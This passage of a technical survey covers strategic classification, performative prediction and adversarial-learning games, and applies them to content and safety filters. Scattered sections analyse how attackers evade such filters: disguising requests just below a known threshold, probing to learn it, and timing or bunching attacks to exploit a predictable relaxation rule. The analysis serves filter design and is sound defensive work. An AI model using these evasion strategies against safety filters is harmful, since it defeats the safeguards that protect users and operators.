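When a rule keeps changing, the current version can stay secret even if people know earlier ones. For example, when universities publish past admission cutoffs, applicants may know last year's cutoff but not this year's. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) asked whether a decision-maker who learns from one applicant after another benefits from hiding the current classifier.

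A manipulation graph shows how applicants can change their applications. Each point is a possible version of an application, and an arrow runs from one version to another if an applicant can turn the first into the second. The largest number of versions that any one application can turn into is $k_{\text{out}}$, and the largest number of applications that can turn into the same version is $k_{\text{in}}$.

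Applicants respond to a weighted average of all past classifiers. The most recent has weight 1, the one before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$, and so on, with the weights then scaled to add up to 1. The memory parameter $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 0, applicants respond almost entirely to the latest classifier. At 0.9, the latest classifier counts for about a tenth of the average, and the weights shrink slowly for older ones.

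With a published classifier, the number of mistakes in the worst case is on the order of $k_{\text{out}} \cdot d$, where $d$ measures how hard the rule would be to learn if nobody adapted. With a hidden one, Shao and colleagues guarantee at most about

$$\frac{k_{\text{in}}}{1-\gamma} \cdot k_{\text{out}} \cdot d$$

mistakes, ignoring constants and a logarithm. If $k_{\text{in}}$ is 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the guarantee is 50 times worse than with a published rule. They also proved that each of the two extra factors is unavoidable in some cases, though not that both can apply in full at once. A more cautious method limits the mistakes to roughly the number of candidate classifiers, which is better when there are only a few.

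The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from people responding to old rules. Suppose the rule has long accepted version A of an application, and the decision-maker then learns that it should accept version B instead. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, B takes seven rounds to outweigh A in applicants' memory, and until then qualified applicants keep choosing A and failing. Shao and colleagues' algorithm gives people time to catch up by keeping each classifier until it has made 12 mistakes, at the same $\gamma$.

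The factor $k_{\text{in}}$ relates to what the decision-maker can learn. People who know the rule and cannot pass have no reason to change their applications, so the decision-maker sees their true features. If people have to guess the rule, they may change their applications even when they cannot pass. Up to $k_{\text{in}}$ different originals could then have produced the application the decision-maker receives, so it learns less from each mistake.

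These results assume that the decision-maker learns the correct verdict after every decision, that some classifier in the set makes no mistakes once everyone responds to it, and that the learning method makes no random choices. Shao and colleagues leave open randomized methods and the case where no perfect classifier exists. Excluding randomized methods is a serious limitation for a filter, because random changes are what make its current setting hard to predict from its past ones. The results also assume that applicants see every past rule exactly, whereas attackers usually have to reconstruct a filter's earlier settings from its answers.

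### Does this apply to safety filters?

In this research, the argument for openness depends on there being people who deserve to pass but must adapt to do so. The people who adapt to a safety filter are mostly attackers, and their success is the harm the filter is meant to prevent. The model of Dong and colleagues fits better because only the spammers adapt in it.

In that case the result of Ghalme and colleagues favours secrecy. Secrecy can only turn acceptances into rejections, and if only attackers adapt, each of those rejections blocks a harmful item that the filter would otherwise have let through. The price of opacity is therefore zero or negative. The delay that Shao and colleagues treat as a drawback also becomes a benefit. If an attacker aims at last month's threshold of 0.70 after the operator has lowered it to 0.55, the filter correctly blocks the request. An operator who followed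 Shao and colleagues' advice to change the rule slowly would lose this advantage.

But people in these models also stay ignorant of the rule for longer than they would in practice. In the models of Ghalme and Cohen, people form a belief about the rule, act on it once and accept the verdict. An attacker can try again, using each blocked request to correct that belief. So secrecy protects a filter only for about as long as it takes an attacker to learn the rule by probing.

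Some harmless users also adapt. A security researcher whose question the filter blocks may reword it, and would benefit from knowing what triggered the block. Such users are likely to learn the rule more slowly than attackers, who have reason to probe systematically and share what they find. In the loan data, secrecy most hurt the applicants who saw few other people's results. Similarly, if a filter's rule stays secret for long, persistent attackers may learn the boundary while ordinary users still have to guess at it.

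Secrecy may also make it harder for an adaptive filter to learn, for the reason behind the factor $k_{\text{in}}$. Attackers who know they cannot pass have no reason to disguise anything, but those who are unsure will send disguised versions. When the filter blocks one, the operator may not be able to tell what the original looked like. Shao and colleagues' worst cases probably exaggerate how much information is lost this way, but the loss affects the data that the filter needs for retraining.

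The interviews in *Content Moderation Futures* describe drawbacks of secrecy that none of the mathematical models include. Users often do not find out which rule they broke, and some do not realize that any moderation took place. Participants said this frustrates people and erodes trust. Platforms also lose useful criticism, because outside experts cannot comment on decisions they cannot see.

Operators can avoid much of this harm without publishing a threshold. Harmless users mainly need to know what the operator forbids and why the filter blocked a particular request. To game the filter, an attacker needs to know how far to change a request, and a stated reason reveals this far less directly than a published threshold would. The reason is still a hint in Cohen and colleagues' sense, because a learning attacker can use it to choose which part of the filter to probe.

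### Legal limits on secrecy

Operators are not always free to keep their rules secret, because regulation sometimes requires transparency where the public interest is at stake, as Hardt and colleagues noted. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, as adopted in 2022, a service that stores users' content, such as a social network, must normally give users a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes their posts. The statement must name the law or term of service that the post broke, describe the facts behind the decision, explain how to challenge it and disclose any use of automated tools. The same duty applies when a service demotes a post so that fewer people see it, which makes it hard for a platform to hide the decision itself.

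The Act also requires services to describe their moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic decision-making, in their terms and conditions. None of these duties requires a platform to tell users a post's score or the threshold it crossed. The duty to give reasons has an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a platform can delete a spammer's posts without explaining how it identified them.

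## Does a filter that keeps retraining settle down?

Suppose harmful requests to the example filter score from 0.70 to 1 before disguise. Every week the operator learns which of the past week's requests were harmful and sets the threshold to the lowest score among them, the highest setting that would have blocked them all. Attackers know the threshold and, when they can, disguise their requests to score 0.01 below it. In the first week they send requests that score 0.69, so the operator lowers the threshold to 0.69. The next week they send requests that score 0.68, and the operator lowers the threshold to 0.68.

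After fifteen weeks the threshold reaches 0.55, and no disguise can get a harmful request below that. The attackers stop disguising their requests, so the lowest harmful score is 0.70 again. The operator raises the threshold back to 0.70, since blocking the harmless requests between 0.55 and 0.70 now seems pointless, and the cycle repeats.

This filter never settles because each retraining fits the threshold to traffic that the previous threshold shaped. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) presents a theory of this kind of feedback. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that considers a customer risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. Operators usually respond to changing data by retraining, and the theory describes when repeated retraining settles.

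### Stable models and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings, such as its weights, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that arrive once the model is in use. A loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an item $z$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

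The model with the lowest performative risk is the performative optimum. It is hard to find, because the operator does not know how the data would respond to a model nobody has tried. Retraining avoids this difficulty by treating the latest data as fixed and choosing the model that fits them best:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{old}})}\,\ell(z;\varphi).$$

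Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the model in use, $\varphi$ is any possible replacement, and $\theta_{\text{new}}$ is the best of them. A model is performatively stable if this retraining step returns the same model. Such a model is already the best fit to the data it produces, so the operator has no reason to replace it.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a stable model need not be optimal. Before each flip, the model receives a feature $X$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and predicts that the probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)X$, where $\mu$ is the feature's own effect on the coin and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the prediction influences the flip.

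Let $\mu$ be 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ be 0.25. A model with $\theta = 0$ always predicts 50 percent, while the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time when $X$ is $+1$. Retraining corrects this by setting $\theta$ to 0.1. But the new prediction of 60 percent raises the true probability of heads to 62.5 percent, so the next retraining sets $\theta$ to 0.125, and the one after that to 0.131. With further retraining, $\theta$ approaches $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, or about 0.133, where both the prediction and the true probability are 63.3 percent.

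The optimum is elsewhere. With squared error as the loss, the performative risk works out to

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2,$$

which is lowest at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 0.2. There the model predicts 70 percent and the coin lands heads only 65 percent of the time. The model is off by five points, but it has made the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Its average loss is 0.230, against 0.232 for the stable model. An operator who started at the optimum and retrained would leave it at once, going first to 0.15 and then back towards 0.133.

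The same gap exists for filters. When people game a classifier, the performative optimum is the classifier that does best after everyone has responded. Jury looks for this classifier in the model of Hardt and colleagues. An operator who only retrains is not looking for it and may move away from it.

### When retraining converges

Whether retraining converges depends first on how strongly the data react to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues measure the difference between two sets of data by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one set into the other if each were a pile of earth. Work here is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. The data are $\varepsilon$-sensitive if changing the model by some amount never changes the data by more than $\varepsilon$ times that amount.

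Two properties of the loss matter as well. Smoothness, written $\beta$, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Strong convexity, written $\gamma$, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

To see why, suppose two different models are each retrained on the data they produce. The two datasets differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the models, and this changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta$ times as much. The more sharply the loss curves around its minimum (the larger $\gamma$ is), the less a change in slope can shift the minimum, so the retrained models are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as the originals. If this factor is 0.5, ten retrainings bring a model about a thousand times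 closer to the stable one.

Perdomo and colleagues found that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is dropped. Without strong convexity, the loss can be a straight line, with its minimum at one end of the permitted range. A tiny change in the data can reverse the line's slope, making retraining jump between the two ends forever, however weakly the data depend on the model. Without smoothness, the loss can have a kink that lets a small change in the data move the best fit a long way. In their example, a sensitivity of 0.1 makes the model alternate between 2 and −5.

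The weekly threshold at the start of this section has a similar fault. The operator sets it using only the lowest harmful score, so adding or removing one request can move it by 0.15.

If the loss is well behaved but the sensitivity is too high, retraining can diverge. The coin example cannot show this because its probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues show it with a model that predicts a single number $\theta$ when the true number is $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. With squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition for convergence is that $\varepsilon$ is below 1.

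| Sensitivity | Successive models, starting from 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | converges to 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no stable model exists |
| 1.5 | 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.125 | grows without limit |

At a sensitivity of 1.5, there is a stable model at −2, but retraining moves the filter away from it unless the filter starts exactly there. So a stable model can exist even when an operator can't reach it by retraining.

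### Retraining against simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a bank whose applicants game its credit model. They used a public data set with ten features for each of 18,357 people, 45 percent of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of these features: how much of their available credit they used, how many open credit lines they had and how many real estate loans they had. The bank predicted defaults with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

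Each applicant responded by shifting every changeable feature by $\varepsilon$ times its weight, in whichever direction made default look less likely. For example, at a sensitivity of $\varepsilon = 25$, everyone would shift a feature with a weight of 0.02 by half a standard deviation. The shifts did not change who would default. The bank then retrained on everyone's altered features, and the process repeated.

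The model stopped changing after a few retrainings at low sensitivities but never settled at high ones. In a smaller version with two features, both changeable, the model jumped back and forth when retrained at high sensitivity.

Only the lowest sensitivity setting, 0.01, met the condition for guaranteed convergence, but retraining also converged at much higher ones. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, reused the simulation and still saw convergence at a sensitivity of 25. Breaking the condition therefore does not mean that retraining will fail. The counterexamples show only that no looser condition of the same kind would guarantee convergence for every problem.

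The bank in the simulation also faces an easier problem than a filter under attack would. Every applicant makes the same small adjustment, nobody invents a new kind of application, and the bank learns everyone's true outcome before it retrains.

### Slow reactions and fewer updates

In the original theory, the data depend only on the current model. Real attackers take time to notice a change, and some keep using tricks that worked against an older version. Brown and colleagues therefore let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model.

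This makes convergence harder to guarantee. With a sensitivity of $\varepsilon$ to both the model and the previous data, the condition becomes

$$\varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\right) < 1.$$

When $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, the limit on sensitivity drops from 1 to one half. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the true number is 1, plus $\varepsilon$ times the model, plus $\varepsilon$ times the previous number. At a sensitivity of 0.75, which would be safe if only the model mattered, each change in the model is 1.5 times as large as the one before.

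They also studied a population whose groups hear about changes at different times. The first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. The operator can retrain every round or wait until all the groups have caught up, and both methods converge under the original condition. With three groups in the credit simulation, waiting took fewer retrainings at sensitivities of 1 and 25, but retraining every round took less time overall.

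The best-informed group had a small advantage that disappeared as the model settled. At a sensitivity of 25, it received 2.37 percent more favourable predictions than the slowest group over the first ten rounds if the bank retrained every round, and 2.09 percent more if it waited. Attackers who learn quickly would have a similar advantage over slower ones after each update to a filter, and would keep it as long as the filter kept changing.

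Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, asked how much data an operator should collect before each update. Under their "greedy" method, the operator updates and deploys the model after every example. Under the "lazy" method, the operator trains on a batch of examples before each deployment, and the batches get larger over time. Both methods converge if $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1.

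In the experiments, greedy deployment worked better when the data reacted weakly to the deployed model, because each update changed the data so little that waiting to deploy had no benefit. Lazy deployment worked better when the data reacted strongly. In the credit simulation at a sensitivity of 100, far outside the range covered by the guarantees, lazy deployment did much better than greedy deployment, and larger batches improved its results further.

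Lazy deployment also needs fewer releases. Ignoring constants, reducing the expected squared distance from the stable model to 0.01 takes on the order of 100 releases with greedy deployment and 10 with lazy deployment and fast-growing batches. Lazy deployment with these batches uses more data in total than greedy deployment.

For a filter, this comparison leaves out a risk of waiting. The longer a version stays in use, the longer attackers can probe it and exploit what they find. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the data shift as soon as the operator deploys a model and then stay the same until the next release. Under that assumption, waiting longer lets the operator learn more about the shifted data without helping the attacker.

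### Neural networks and sudden jumps

The results so far require a loss that is strongly convex in the model's weights, which rules out neural networks. They also measure changes in a model by changes in its weights, although attackers never see the weights. Two networks with very different weights can give every request the same score, and attackers would respond to them identically.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, measure changes in the predictions instead. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the prediction, as squared error is, and retraining a sufficiently flexible network brings it close to a stable model. But the result requires a stricter assumption about the data, which is that changing the model can make some items more or less common but cannot produce items that never occurred under another model. An attacker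 who responds to an update with a new kind of disguise breaks this assumption.

The main example is a social media user who rewords a post after the platform rejects it. In the model, the filter rejects each post with some probability, and the user replaces a rejected post with another drawn at random. Real users, and especially attackers, would pick a version they expected to pass.

The guarantee is also narrow. For neural networks, it applies in this example only if the filter has more than a two-thirds chance of rejecting even the safest-looking post, which is too strict for any platform to run. Mofakhami and colleagues tested a small network on credit data, and had rejected applicants replace the features they could change with those of a randomly chosen person. Retraining converged when the minimum rejection rate was 70 or 90 percent, as the theory predicted.

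A threshold causes a further problem, because a slight change in a score can turn a pass into a block. Suppose a filter estimates what share of one kind of request is harmful, and blocks that kind if the estimate is at least one half. Attackers send so many of these requests when the filter allows them that nearly all are harmful, then leave when it blocks them, so that almost none are. If the operator retrains on the latest round alone, the estimate alternates between about 1 and about 0 forever. Perdomo and colleagues use the same pattern to show that a stable model may not exist.

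*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gets around this by allowing a mixture of models. The operator keeps every version trained so far and picks one at random each time. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the versions produced.

The proof uses regret, which is the total loss of a sequence of models minus the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. Many standard training methods keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, whatever data arrive. The average regret per round, which is also the amount by which the mixture falls short of being stable, therefore shrinks towards zero. For strongly convex losses, the shortfall is on the order of $\log(T)/T$. The argument does not require the data to react weakly or smoothly.

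It also avoids a computational problem. When the reaction is too strong for the convergence condition, a stable single model may exist but be impractical to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* showed that finding one is then PPAD-hard. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding one.

The result extends to several operators whose models affect each other's data, such as platforms that face the same spammers. An earlier guarantee required the square root of the sum of the squares of the operators' $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ values to be below 1. Four platforms with a value of 0.6 each would fail this test because their combined value is 1.2, although each would pass on its own. Farina and Perdomo do not need this limit if every operator uses a method with low regret.

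Their examples of such methods still need a loss that is convex or has a related property, so the guarantees do not carry over directly to filters built on large neural networks. A mixture's stability also depends on people responding to the version in use at the time. Attackers who knew the whole mixture might instead choose disguises that passed most of its versions.

### What a stable filter can still let through

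In the example of requests that attackers flood and abandon, the operator can stop the estimate from swinging by retraining on all past data instead of only the latest round. Starting from 0, the estimate goes to 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.43, and gradually settles at 0.5. But the filter blocks this kind of request only when the estimate is at least 0.5, so it still lets the flood through every other round, on a schedule the attackers can predict.

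A filter can even be stable while missing every attack. Suppose attackers disguise their requests so well that the filter cannot tell them from a common type of harmless coding question, and only one in a thousand requests that look like this is harmful. If the operator considers a missed attack less than 999 times as bad as a false positive, the best-fitting filter lets them all through. Retraining on the resulting traffic leads to the same decision.

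Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the loss is strongly convex and the data react weakly to the model. The distance between them is at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data react, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly convex the loss is. This bound allows a large gap when the data react strongly. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable model has the highest performative risk of any model.

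A variant of the coin shows how this can happen. Suppose the feature has no effect of its own, so $\mu$ is 0, the sensitivity is raised to 0.75, and $\theta$ stays between −0.5 and 0.5. Retraining from 0.4 gives 0.3, then 0.225, and tends to 0. The performative risk is $0.25 - 0.5\theta^2$, which is highest at 0. Each retraining is the best response to the latest flips but makes the next flips harder to predict, and in the limit the coin is fair and the model can only guess.

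Most of these convergence results also assume that people's behaviour changes smoothly as the model changes. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) identifies this assumption as the main difference between performative prediction and other models of gaming, which start from what people want. The original version of performative prediction also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data both times. That assumption would fail if an operator went back to last year's filter and attackers had learned its weaknesses in the meantime.

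Brown and colleagues drop that rule, but they still assume a fixed pattern of response and describe their adversary as weaker than a malicious one. They add that an operator has no clear way to check whether such a pattern exists or how sensitive it is. An attacker who wants to keep a filter from settling could hold back during one retraining and attack heavily before the next, or could deliberately corrupt the training data.

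Farina and Perdomo's method does cover such attackers, since they also prove a version in which the data can depend in any way on the models deployed so far. But this version guarantees only that no single model would have done much better on the data that actually arrived. A stricter filter might have led attackers to give up, and then much of that data would never have existed. The comparison includes the attacks that the stricter filter would have blocked and its false positives on the same traffic, but leaves out the attacks it would have deterred later.

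## Does planning ahead or updating faster favour the defender?

An operator who only retrains always fits the filter to past attacks. The operator can instead plan ahead, like Jury in the model of Hardt and colleagues, and choose the filter that will do best once attackers have responded. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, developed a way to train a filter when its operator moves first in such a game, and tested it on real email.

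### Training a filter for the spammer's reply

Their filter is linear, so an email with features $x$ gets the score $w\cdot x$, where $w$ is the list of weights. Let $x_i$ be the original version of email $i$ and $u_i$ the version its sender chooses after seeing the filter. The label $y_i$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate email. In the version that did best in their tests, the operator wants to minimize

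$$F(w,u) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot u_i}\right) + \frac{\rho_F}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The first term is high when spam gets low scores or legitimate email gets high ones. The second penalizes large weights, which would make the filter depend too much on the particular emails in the training set. The senders want to minimize

$$S(w,u) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\left(1+e^{\,w\cdot u_i}\right) + \frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|u_i-x_i\|^2.$$

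The first term is high when emails of any kind get high scores, and the second is the penalty for altering them. A small $\rho_S$ means the penalty for disguising an email is small.

These two aims conflict but are not exact opposites. Spammers want their messages delivered and gain nothing when the filter blocks someone else's legitimate email. Brückner and Scheffer therefore consider it too pessimistic to assume, as earlier researchers often did, that a spammer tries to do the filter as much damage as possible.

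The operator has to solve one minimization inside another:

$$\min_w\; F(w,u^*(w)), \qquad u^*(w) = \arg\min_u\, S(w,u).$$

Problems of this kind are NP-hard in general, even when every function in them is linear. But in this game the senders' best response has a simple form. The cheapest way to lower an email's score is to change its features in proportion to the filter's weights, so $u_i = x_i - t_i w$, with

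$$t_i = \frac{1}{\rho_S}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot u_i}}.$$

Brückner and Scheffer replace the inner minimization with this equation, which leaves one unknown number, $t_i$, per email. A standard solver then searches for $w$ and all the $t_i$ together, but it may find only a local optimum. The method also allows changes that are impossible in real emails, such as adding half a word.

The second fraction in the formula is close to 1 for emails with high scores and close to 0 for emails with low ones, so in the model spammers alter their messages a lot and other people hardly at all. When disguising a message took little effort, the computed response added or removed about 32 words per spam message and 3 per legitimate one. This is more realistic than assuming that harmless senders adapt as much as spammers do.

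### When neither side sees the other's move

A Stackelberg game assumes that spammers know the whole filter, but email providers do not publish theirs. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) therefore studies a game in which both sides choose at the same time. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

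Preparing for an equilibrium makes sense only if there is exactly one. If there are two, the operator might prepare for one while the spammers play the other, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both sides. *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) gave conditions for a single equilibrium, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof, and the 2012 paper replaced it.

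The new proof first needs some conditions to ensure that an equilibrium exists. The losses must be smooth and convex, the penalties on weights and alterations strongly convex, and each side's possible choices must form a closed, bounded and convex set. To rule out a second equilibrium, the two sides' losses must also curve equally at every score, as the logarithms above do. There is a further condition on the penalties, which for these losses comes to

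$$\rho_F\,\rho_S \ge 1$$

if every email counts equally. So the cheaper it is to disguise an email, the more the operator has to hold down the filter's weights. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In tests where the product was as low as a quarter, searches from different starting points still found the same equilibrium. Further below the limit, some searches failed to settle or began to approach different equilibria.

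### Tests on later email

Both papers used the same four collections of email. One provider supplied 169,612 messages from 2007 to 2010. Another collection combined mailing lists with spam from 1999 to 2006, and a third consisted largely of the researchers' own mail. The fourth was TREC 2007, a standard research collection that covers only about three months. The researchers trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest 4,000 in a collection. They tested it on the later mail, divided into 20 successive periods, and repeated the procedure 20 times.

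This gave 80 comparisons for each pair of methods. The Stackelberg filter had a significantly higher F1 than ordinary logistic regression in 57 of them and a significantly lower one in 5. The corresponding counts were 69 and 6 against a support vector machine, another standard linear classifier, but only 16 and 14 against the filter trained for simultaneous moves. Preparing for some response by the attacker therefore mattered much more than assuming the right order of moves.

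The advantage was small on TREC 2007, probably because the mail changed little in three months. It also shrank when the filters had more training emails. The filters for simultaneous moves took up to 150 times as long to train as ordinary ones.

The later spam in these tests was real, but its senders were not responding to these filters. The results show that the filters' performance declined less over time, but they are weaker evidence of how the filters would perform against spammers who had studied them. Brückner and colleagues also simulated spammers who respond exactly as the simultaneous-move model predicts. The table compares the F1 of ordinary logistic regression with that of the filter prepared for this response.

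| Email collection | Ordinary filter, spam unchanged | Prepared filter, spam unchanged | Ordinary filter, spam altered | Prepared filter, spam altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's email, preparation gained 0.013 if the spammers responded and lost 0.033 if they did not, so it was worthwhile only if they responded more than about 72 percent of the time. On the mailing lists, 14 percent was enough. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of preparation, since the simulated spammers responded in exactly the way the filter was prepared for.

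The operator also has to choose $\rho_S$, which sets how easy it is in the model for spammers to disguise their mail. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from the newest mail available before the test period, but changing it made almost no difference to the results on that mail. They concluded that $\rho_S$ is hard to estimate without labelled examples of the future mail or extra knowledge about the spammers.

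*Prediction Games*, a doctoral thesis by Brückner (2012), also let the filter move last. The operator saw the new emails before training, without knowing which were spam, and gave more weight to old labelled emails that resembled the new ones. Filters trained this way hardly did better than ordinary ones. Moving last is less useful if the operator cannot yet tell new attacks from harmless mail.

### Defenders who update faster than attackers

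*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) argues that the order of moves depends on how often each side updates. The paper calls a defender proactive if it updates more slowly than the attackers, and reactive if it updates faster.

When a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing emails that get past it. If the filter instead retrains every few hours and spammers change their templates only once a week, a template's success depends mostly on the retrained filter. The spammers then become the leaders, with the filter as the follower, and do best by choosing the template that leads to the retraining most favourable to them.

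Let $L(\mu,\theta)$ be the defender's loss and $R(\mu,\theta)$ the attackers' loss when the attackers behave in some way $\mu$ and the filter has settings $\theta$. Write $\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta)$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)$ for each side's best response to the other. The two possible equilibria are

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\mu_{\mathrm{BR}}(\theta),\theta) \quad\text{and}\quad \mu^* = \arg\min_\mu R(\mu,\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu)).$$

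Zrnic and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, ordinary learning methods converge to an equilibrium where the defender leads if it updates much more slowly than the attackers, and to one where the attackers lead if it updates much faster. Neither side needs to know the other's loss in advance.

They cite a reversal of this kind among ride-hailing drivers, who sometimes switched off their apps together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then came back online.

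In two standard models, Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides can prefer the attackers to lead, although the example suggests that a fast defender is easy to manipulate. The simpler model is linear regression. Suppose a lender predicts how much each applicant will repay by multiplying one number about them by a weight. The right weight for honest numbers is 1, but applicants can inflate theirs by up to 3.

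If the lender commits first, everyone inflates by 3. The lender's best choice is a weight of only 0.1, so each applicant's prediction rises by 0.3, and the lender's average loss is 0.45. If the applicants commit first, they inflate by only 1, because inflating more would make the lender lower the weight so far that they would gain less overall. The lender then sets the weight to 0.5, which raises predictions by 0.5 and reduces the lender's average loss to 0.25.

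This example is artificial because everyone inflates by the same amount. A lender who could subtract a constant from every prediction would lose nothing under either order.

The other model is closer to a safety filter. The defender uses logistic regression, and only those who deserve rejection disguise themselves, by shifting their features up to a fixed limit. Zrnic and colleagues proved that, whatever the original data, neither side does worse when the attackers lead than when the defender does. In some cases both do better. The likely reason is that the attackers again hold back, since a large disguise makes the retrained classifier rely less on the features they can change.

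In simulations with one feature, both sides benefited from this order when at least half of the population could disguise themselves and the limit was high. The benefit disappeared when only a tenth could, or when the limit was halved. Attackers often make up a small share of a real filter's traffic, so the benefit may be rare in practice.

The attackers in this model also act as a single group. A spammer who is one of thousands has little reason to hold back, because the filter retrains on everyone's spam. Likewise, if each applicant in the lending example ignores their own small effect on the lender, they all inflate by 3, and even a very fast lender ends up with a weight of 0.1 and a loss of 0.45.

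Whether a filter adapts fast enough also depends on the attack. Adapting within a day is fast against a spammer who changes templates every week, but slow against an attacker who can find a threshold from only seven answers.

### When the two sides' aims are opposed

The shared preference for letting attackers lead cannot survive if one side's loss is exactly the other's gain. An order of moves that is better for the defender is then worse for the attackers. But the defender still has a reason to be fast, because in such a game moving second is never a disadvantage:

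$$\max_\mu \min_\theta L(\mu,\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta \max_\mu L(\mu,\theta).$$

The left side is the defender's loss when the attackers lead, and the right side is the loss when the defender leads.

Suppose a filter can run only one of two detectors, each of which catches a different disguise. If the operator commits to a detector first, attackers use the disguise it misses and every attack passes. If the attackers commit to a disguise first, the operator switches to the matching detector and blocks every attack.

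A slow operator can remove this disadvantage by picking a detector at random for each request. Half of the attacks then pass, whichever disguise the attackers use. A fast operator can do no better against attackers who also choose at random. In any game with opposed aims and a finite number of options, the order of moves stops mattering once both sides can randomize (the minimax theorem). Speed therefore helps most when one side would otherwise be predictable.

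Most safety filters fall between these cases. A successful attack benefits the attacker and harms the operator, but a false positive harms the operator, usually without benefiting the attacker.

### Waiting for the filter to relax

The games so far leave out attackers who plan over many updates, although such planning is how an attacker can exploit a known update rule. Brückner treated each round as a new game, partly because testing repeated play would need a real opponent for several rounds.

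Suppose a filter stops 90 percent of attacks when strict and 50 percent when lax. It becomes strict after any attack and relaxes after two quiet weeks. Someone who attacks every week always meets the strict filter and averages 0.10 successes a week. Someone who attacks every third week makes a third as many attempts but always meets the lax filter, so half of the attempts succeed. That averages 0.167 successes a week, two thirds more than attacking every week.

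If the filter requires $q$ quiet weeks, a patient attacker succeeds $0.5/(q+1)$ times a week. Three quiet weeks reduce this to 0.125, and four reduce it to 0.10, so waiting no longer has any advantage. In general, waiting stops being worthwhile when

$$q+1 \ge \frac{\text{chance of success when lax}}{\text{chance of success when strict}}.$$

A strict filter that stops more attacks therefore has to stay on for longer. If it stopped 99 percent of attacks instead of 90, the operator would need 49 quiet weeks to remove the advantage.

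Randomness helps only a little here. Suppose the filter has a one-half chance of relaxing after each quiet week, so relaxing still takes two weeks on average, and attackers cannot see when it happens. Their best plan is to attack every second week, which gives them 0.15 successes a week instead of 0.167.

Waiting also fails if someone else attacks during the quiet weeks, because the filter then stays strict. The trick therefore suits a single determined attacker or a group that can coordinate.

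More seriously, attackers may be able to save up their attempts. Suppose an attacker sends three attacks in the third week, and the filter does not tighten until that week is over. The average rises to 0.5 successes a week, the same as against a filter that is always lax. To prevent this, the filter has to tighten during the burst. Requiring more quiet weeks does not help, because the attacker just saves up more attacks.

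### Exploiting a filter that learns from its record

If someone attacks every third week, the filter is strict in the two weeks without an attack and lax in the week of the attack. A filter that was always lax would let through just as many of these attacks and avoid the extra false positives of the strict weeks, so the rule's regret keeps growing.

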